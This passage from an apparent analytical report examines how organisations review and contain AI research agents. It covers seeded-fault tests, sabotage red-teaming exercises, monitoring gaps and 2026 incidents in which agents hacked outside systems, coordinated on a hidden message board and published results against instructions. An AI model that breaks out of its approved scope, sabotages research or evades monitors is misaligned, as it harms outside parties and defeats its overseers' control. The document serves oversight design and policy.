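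The standard error measures how much the catch rate would typically vary if the team repeated the test with 40 new proposals of the same kind. The formula is an approximation. Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, gives a range of 65 to 90 per cent. If reviewers catch all 40 proposals, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true catch rate could still be as low as 93 per cent.

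This uncertainty affects how many bad experiments run. In the invented laboratory, the automated reviewer flags 22.5 of the 25 bad experiments each week. If people stop 92 per cent of the flagged experiments, about four bad ones run each week, compared with about ten if people stop 68 per cent.

Forty seeds are also too few to detect a modest decline. If reviewers stop only 28 of 40 the next quarter, the rate has fallen by ten points, but the standard error of the difference is also about ten points. Planting 160 would halve the standard error and take 80 reviewer-hours, or 3 per cent of the quarter's total. The team should spread the seeds over the quarter. Forty in one week would raise the share of flags that are correct from 18 to 39 per cent, and reviewers who find that many bad proposals will probably look harder than usual.

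Seeds should enter at the start of the process, because giving them straight to human reviewers leaves the automated reviewer untested. If the automated reviewer flags 90 per cent of seeds and people stop 80 per cent of those, the process catches 72 per cent of all seeds. The launch software must block any seed that somebody approves.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the test reveals only known types of failure. Nobody in the invented laboratory would have planted the software-repair experiment, because it looked harmless. The reviewers' 80 per cent is therefore probably too high for dangers that nobody has thought of.

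### Tracing defects back to their review

A retrospective examines work that has already passed review. To build the defect record that Chan and colleagues propose, a company would randomly sample agents' code changes, data analyses and records of how they monitored training runs. It would also note how much help each reviewer got from AI and report defects by severity.

Comparing fault rates between levels of review can mislead. Suppose the invented laboratory finds serious faults in 12 of 400 experiments that people reviewed (3 per cent) and in 16 of 1,600 that only software approved (1 per cent). The higher rate doesn't mean human review made the experiments worse, because people received the riskiest ones. To measure what human review adds, the laboratory could send a random half of its borderline, low-harm proposals to people and leave the other half to the software.

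Chan and colleagues warn that "human review" can mean a quick glance or a detailed audit, which makes companies hard to compare. The defect count also depends on later tests and monitoring, so a laboratory that barely looks for defects will score well. These later checks may also be better at catching people's errors than AI systems' errors.

Reid and colleagues suggest a quicker test of the reviewers themselves. Reviewers reconstruct a finished piece of agents' work, explaining what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have intervened. The organisation measures their accuracy, time taken and confidence, and records which handoffs between agents they missed. Reviewers who are confident but wrong are especially worrying because they see no reason to ask for help.

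### Rehearsing sabotage

A seeded fault can test whether reviewers notice an honest mistake, but an agent might also try to defeat the review. Oversight red-teaming, as Chan and colleagues call it, gives an AI system explicit instructions to subvert research, for example by spoiling experiments or manipulating results. It then measures the percentage of these actions that the company's production oversight would detect, overall and for each type of task.

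The result shows what the oversight can catch, but not how well staff routinely use it or how often agents would attempt sabotage without instructions. The exercise has to take place in a sandbox, which makes it less realistic and may change how the model behaves. Chan and colleagues also expect companies with strong results to publish selectively. They consider detailed breakdowns more sensitive than totals because a breakdown could reveal where oversight is weakest.

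They also propose counting real subversion attempts in everyday research. This count will be too low if agents evade detection, and some apparent sabotage may be a misunderstood instruction. Exercises with staged attempts can help interpret the count. If the invented laboratory finds 12 real attempts in a year and detects 60 per cent of the staged ones in its exercises, the true number would be about 20 if real attempts are as easy to detect as staged ones, and higher if they are better hidden.

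### Signs of a failing review

Several readings suggest that a review has stopped working, and each has a follow-up check that helps rule out a harmless cause. The figures are invented.

| Reading | Example | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in seconds | A reviewer approves a 300-word declaration after ten seconds, when reading it takes over a minute | Ask the reviewer to explain what the experiment does |
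| Override rate near zero | Reviewers reject one in 500 of the automated reviewer's recommendations | Plant bad proposals that arrive with a recommendation to approve |
| Seeded faults missed | Reviewers stop 12 of 40 | Look for a shared type of fault, reviewer or time of day, then repeat with new seeds |
| Outsiders find defects first | Another company reports an intrusion before the laboratory knows of it | Find out who inside had seen a sign, and what they did about it |

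The second check helps to explain a low override rate. If human reviewers still catch the planted proposals, the automated reviewer may have improved. If they approve the planted proposals, they are probably following its advice without reading the proposals themselves.

The last reading is the most serious, because every internal check has failed by the time an outsider reports the problem. The best-documented incident of 2026 became known through an outsider's report.

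### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The date comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What somebody noticed | What they did |
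|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July response |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led on-call staff to the message board | They decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI staff opened a security incident after an outage | They repaired the affected service and the evaluations resumed |
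| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the evaluation, and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, two weeks after the alert that on-call staff had judged harmless and eight days before the alert that started the full investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again and learned that both companies had found the same stolen credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

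In June, the monitoring raised an alarm and people traced the cause, but those who decided whether to continue lacked some of the relevant information. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It is now writing rules for when staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop or restart a run, and who notifies affected outsiders. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an hour could pass before a run is paused.

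Coverage was also incomplete. OpenAI's monitors already read agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations behind the breach. A high catch rate in the monitored work would not have been evidence about those evaluations. Seeded faults therefore have to go into every stream of work, including evaluations.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tool-using training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It calculates that the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight from the same incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar problem.

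Outside investigators had a narrower task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed signs of May, June and 5 July fell outside that period, so the public account of them comes mainly from OpenAI.

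The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though investigators could publish basic facts sooner by doing a narrower one.

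OpenAI had caught an earlier problem itself. Its post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that published results on a public website after being told to post them only internally. OpenAI noticed this and other unwanted behaviour during limited, monitored use by staff, and paused access. Tests before that use had not revealed the problems. The post gives no dates for the incidents or the pause, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published results, but other people had already seen them and used the method in their own work.

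Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reads a whole session and can pause it. The company then replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards, much as Reid and colleagues recommend. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not publish a catch rate, and the model may not have repeated the same action in each replay. One of the "low severity" misses was an attempt to get into other employees' computing environments without good reason, which another reviewer might have rated more severe.

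The 20 July post said that OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention since restoring access. On the same day, staff were linking agents in a less closely monitored evaluation to the Hugging Face breach. The absence of serious circumvention in monitored work is therefore weak evidence about the rest of a company's research.

The third case came to light when OpenAI's announcement of the first led Anthropic to search its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models taking hacking tests had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified all three incidents the next. It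 notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the access.

These incidents went unnoticed because nobody had looked closely enough at existing records. They involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so a random audit would have needed to cover about 55,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the six. A targeted search found them all in two days. Anthropic says that live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and it is expanding its monitoring and its checks on outside suppliers.

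Some agents stopped or refused to take part, but this did not replace an alarm. One of the three Claude models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but Anthropic learned of that case only through the July review. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's full investigation began only with the alert of 19 July. Agents need a way to tell a person that they have left their approved scope, and an instruction to use it.

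These cases cannot show how often incidents go unnoticed, because they include only those that somebody found and a company disclosed. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases mostly record harms after they become public, and that companies don't report less visible failures because they worry about their reputations. For example, OpenAI failed to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki page.

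### Approval and containment

Reviewers decide whether an experiment should run, while containment limits what agents can do once it is running. The incidents of 2026 are mainly evidence about containment and monitoring. A careful reviewer could reasonably have approved the hacking tests at both companies, because companies need such tests to decide which safeguards a model requires. Reading the plans for longer would not necessarily have prevented the breaches, since the plans did not include attacks on outside companies.

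Some weaknesses were nevertheless visible before launch. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Neither company had noticed. The invented laboratory's launch check on network access is meant to catch this kind of mismatch.

OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer of the test's design could also have asked what an agent should do when a task seems impossible. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop safely in that situation.

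The clearest failures of approval came after launch. On 27 June and again after 5 July, people at OpenAI allowed evaluations to continue or restart without understanding the warning signs colleagues had seen. A restart can look routine because someone has already approved the experiment. Some of the faults seeded in the invented laboratory should therefore be in restart requests, such as a proposal to resume an evaluation while another team's warning is unresolved.

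## What to do when there are more experiments than reviewers can handle

Even if every check works as intended, the invented laboratory's ten reviewers don't have time for all of them. They have 200 hours a week, and the checks need 292:

| Work | Hours a week | Does it grow with the number of launches? |
|---|---|---|
| Agendas and permissions | 42 | No |
| The 100 most demanding proposals | 150 | Yes |
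| Proposals that the automated reviewer flags | 61 | Yes |
| Sampling audits | 30 | No |
| Agents' alerts about unlisted abilities | 7.5 | No |
| Seeded faults | 1.5 | No |

The managers can close the 92-hour gap by slowing the agents, hiring more reviewers, letting software make more of the decisions, or reviewing less and relying on containment and later checks.

### Slowing the agents

Reid and colleagues would build the limit into the system, so that it adds delay, pauses low-priority agents or brings in more reviewers once the load passes a threshold. The invented laboratory's launch software could add up the expected review time for proposals and hold back launches when the total reaches 200 hours. It should count a fixed 30 or 90 minutes per proposal, because if it used the reviewers' actual speed, skimming would let more launches through.

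The work that doesn't grow with launches takes 81 hours. That leaves 119 hours for work that needs 211 at the present pace:

launches allowed = 5,000 × 119 ÷ 211 ≈ 2,800 a week

The laboratory could instead hold back only the demanding proposals, delaying 62 of the 100 each week and letting nearly everything else run. But the delayed proposals would include many of the laboratory's newest ideas, and agents would have a reason to describe a demanding experiment as an ordinary one. Agents can also get around a limit on all launches by packing five studies into one launch.

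Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which slow work more selectively. When the people responsible for a piece of research can't explain it, that research stops until they can. If the staff behind one of the invented laboratory's 25 agendas failed an audit, about 200 experiments a week would stop, which would free only about eight review hours. The audits therefore do little to shorten the queue, but they halt work that people no longer understand. When staff leave, the remaining team also has to show that it understands the work it is still extending, and Bodkin and colleagues consider two months a reasonable time to do this for an important system.

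Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a broader case for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment, the work of making models pursue what people intend. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Now, he says, researchers can see in detail what can go wrong in current models.

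Many of the people who build AI models want at least the option of slowing AI development. As of July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory, went further in September. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

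The main objection to slowing down is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that progress may soon require a slowdown but that no lab can do it alone. Each company may prefer that all slow down, yet each does better by continuing, whatever the others do.

Anthropic has since slowed a little on its own. In November it adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make later ones more capable, and it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. So one company can accept some delay. But Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, and the wait Anthropic adopted by itself is between a sixth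 and a quarter of that, which rather supports the objection.

A waiting period gives reviewers time to test a new model and raise the level of audits before it starts work. Unlike a limit on launches, it doesn't shorten the queue. In the invented laboratory, agents running on the old model would still launch 10,000 experiments during the 14 days.

### Letting software decide more

Some companies are already moving this way. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, and puts Anthropic at the third step. At that step, automatic reviews check the agents' work and people manage by exception, stepping in only when something looks wrong. He says the company is pushing towards a fourth step, at which Claude starts most of the agents and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

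Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that he barely looks at raw code any more, and that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven work. A colleague who posts as "roon" says people have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one produced.

Software can read every proposal without tiring. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, it also stopped far more of the commands than the paid testers did. If reviewers under pressure approve nearly everything, letting software make the routine decisions may weaken review only slightly and give reviewers more time for the hard cases.

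If a laboratory uses an automated reviewer, people have to trust a system that they can't easily check. Bengio and colleagues warn that, as developers use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Reid and colleagues add that an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the system it judges, or lean towards agreeing with it. Agents may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses if developers train them on its scores. A laboratory should therefore keep the automated reviewer's verdicts out of the agents' training.

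Bodkin and colleagues reject AI review as a substitute for human understanding until someone proves it adequate. They cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. This is a fair criticism of managing by exception, but it applies equally to a person who approves 50 proposals in ten minutes. The laboratory can at least test the automated reviewer with deliberately planted faults, as it tests people, though a good score is much stronger evidence for automating decisions about routine experiments than about new ones.

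Some people who support automated review also support slowing down. For example, Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists Cherny among the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier".

### What each choice would cost

Suppose a GPU-hour costs the invented laboratory $2 and a reviewer's 20 hours a week cost $150,000 a year.

| Choice | What happens each week | Main cost |
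|---|---|---|
| Limit all launches | 2,800 experiments run instead of 5,000 | About 22,000 GPU-hours, worth $44,000, lie idle or go to other work |
| Limit demanding proposals | 38 of the 100 go ahead | The newest ideas wait |
| Hire five reviewers | All 5,000 can run | About $14,000 in pay |
| Let software decide more | All 5,000 can run | One or two more bad experiments run |

Hiring looks cheapest, at about a third of the cost of the idle processors. But with five more reviewers, the team would be busy 97 per cent of the time, so proposals would still queue long after any busy spell. Seven more would lower that to 86 per cent. People who can foresee what an unfamiliar experiment might do are also scarce. If the agents doubled their output under the same agendas, the laboratory would need 26 reviewers in all, so hiring works only while recruitment keeps up with the agents' output.

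For the last row, the laboratory adds a second stage to its automated screening, with the error rates that Anthropic measured for its full system. Reading flags then takes 20 hours instead of 61. Software alone decides 34 of the 100 demanding proposals, which saves the other 51 hours. The estimate of one or two more bad experiments assumes that ten of the week's 25 bad proposals are among those 100, that people stop 80 per cent of the bad proposals they read, and that people and software miss different ones. If both miss the same ones, human review adds less protection, and automating these decisions lets through fewer additional bad experiments than the table shows.

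### Reviewing less

A laboratory could also let experiments run without anyone judging them beforehand, and put its effort into sandboxes, monitoring and audits. Elon Musk took a version of this position in September. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. Some researchers want to go further and have AI do research without human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues cite two examples, a research agenda by Lu and colleagues and a startup called Recursive. Both acknowledge that making such research safe is an unsolved problem.

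There is a reasonable case for reviewing fewer experiments and relying more on containment. Reading plans would probably not have stopped the 2026 breaches or revealed the invented repair model's new skill. Containment also covers experiments that an agent never declared. Reid and colleagues suggest controls that need no reviewer, such as shutting agents down after a set time and limiting how many helpers they can start.

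If the hypothetical laboratory stopped reviewing its 100 demanding proposals before launch, it would free 150 hours of reviewer time, enough to cover the shortfall and carry out 116 more audits. With 176 audits a week, the chance of finding a fault that affects 1 per cent of experiments would rise from 45 to 83 per cent. The chance of finding a single dangerous experiment among the 5,000 would still be under 4 per cent.

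When there are more experiments than reviewers can handle, it is reasonable to spend less review on those whose outputs staff can delete and whose sandbox they have tested. Training a model on working exploits fails the first condition as soon as a copy leaves the laboratory. Holding back a release doesn't prevent harm that happens during research. Some of the models in the 2026 incidents had not been released, and containment failed in those incidents too.

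### Who should choose

Research managers know best how much harm a delay does, but companies judge them by results, which gives them a reason to call the queue manageable. An independent risk team has the opposite bias, because it takes the blame for accidents and loses nothing when research is delayed. Reid and colleagues describe what happens when organisations want to deploy general-purpose agents. Assessors have to sign off a system whose possible actions nobody can list. Many refuse, and then either the system never gets past the trial stage or engineers restrict what it may do until it fits a traditional assessment.

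Reid and colleagues leave open how such assessments should change. An organisation could approve an agent's plans instead of the agent, as with experiment declarations. Or it could treat the agent like an apprentice and extend trust as evidence builds up, although an agent, unlike an apprentice, can't answer for its mistakes. A person has to hold that responsibility, and naming the person may improve the decision. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable checked automated advice more thoroughly.

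A board meets too rarely to run a weekly review queue, but it can set the rules for it. In the invented laboratory, the board could fix the maximum review load and the kinds of experiment that always need a person. The head of risk, who reports to the board, would control the throttle and could tighten it on their own. Research managers would decide which work to hold back when it applies. Only the board could loosen the throttle, and it would have to record its reasons, so people with waiting projects could not raise the limit themselves.

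AI developers have published less about what to do when there are too many experiments to review than about what to do with dangerous models. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and that it will slow or stop work it can't sufficiently safeguard. The OpenAI and Anthropic safety frameworks both name who decides about dangerous models, but neither limits how many experiments agents may launch for each reviewer.

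OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and used the time to harden its research environments and extend monitoring. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. When reviewers fall behind gradually, however, there may never be a similar event that forces a lab to consider pausing.

### Checks from outside the company

An outsider could check whether a company keeps to its own limit. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, a third-party team with ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they could check a company's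 practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". In the invented laboratory, they could compare the launch log with the review log and learn within a day whether the throttle had ever been off.

The weak point of outside review is evaluators' access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised it, but the newsletter writer thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting full employee-like access because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's redactions from METR's published assessment reflect a similar concern. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have still been useful, but they cover the company's overall risk and don't replace checks on each experiment.

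Existing audit standards leave the same gap. Bodkin and colleagues note that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, doesn't require access to the development process, the code or the staff. In a more demanding scheme by Brundage and colleagues, the top three of four levels call for audits that last months and include staff interviews.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that frontier training runs should continue only if they have a safety case. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this run can't reach outside systems", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For one of the invented laboratory's campaigns, the evidence might be a failed attempt to break out of the sandbox, a security test at every checkpoint, and records showing that the monitor alerts staff within 30 minutes. A reviewer would examine one argument instead of hundreds of plans, and the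 training would stop if later evidence contradicted that argument.

The method is far from proven for agents. Researchers have sketched how a company could make the case that it can safely use a model that might be working against it, but Bodkin and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case. A company that writes its own case will also tend to look for evidence that supports it, so somebody outside the project has to try to refute the case.

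### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering internal experiments. Developers of the largest models must, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any such assessments, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore comply while agents launch thousands of experiments that nobody reads, as long as it manages catastrophic risk as its framework describes.

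New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting serious incidents. The Decoder describes both laws and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic backed. Transparency can reveal that a company has too few reviewers, but it doesn't require the company to slow its agents or hire more people.

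Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and consider capabilities such as automating AI research. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so they may not cover a model used only inside the company. Bodkin and colleagues argue more generally that rules triggered by public release miss the risks of automated research.

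Government intervention in 2026 also centred on access to models. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law that would reach further inside companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, along with embedded evaluators and the 60 to 90-day wait. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) adds that authorities could stop the training or use of extremely capable models that fall short of safety standards, and that the wait would have narrow exceptions for safety and alignment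 testing. Some critics consider the proposal too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Even a law like Amodei's would depend on companies reporting honestly. thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy, and worries that companies will prepare one document for the law and work from another. Numbers from logs are harder to tailor to a legal requirement. A regulator could ask each company how many experiments its agents launched, how many a person reviewed, and how long the reviews took, and could have embedded evaluators check the answers.
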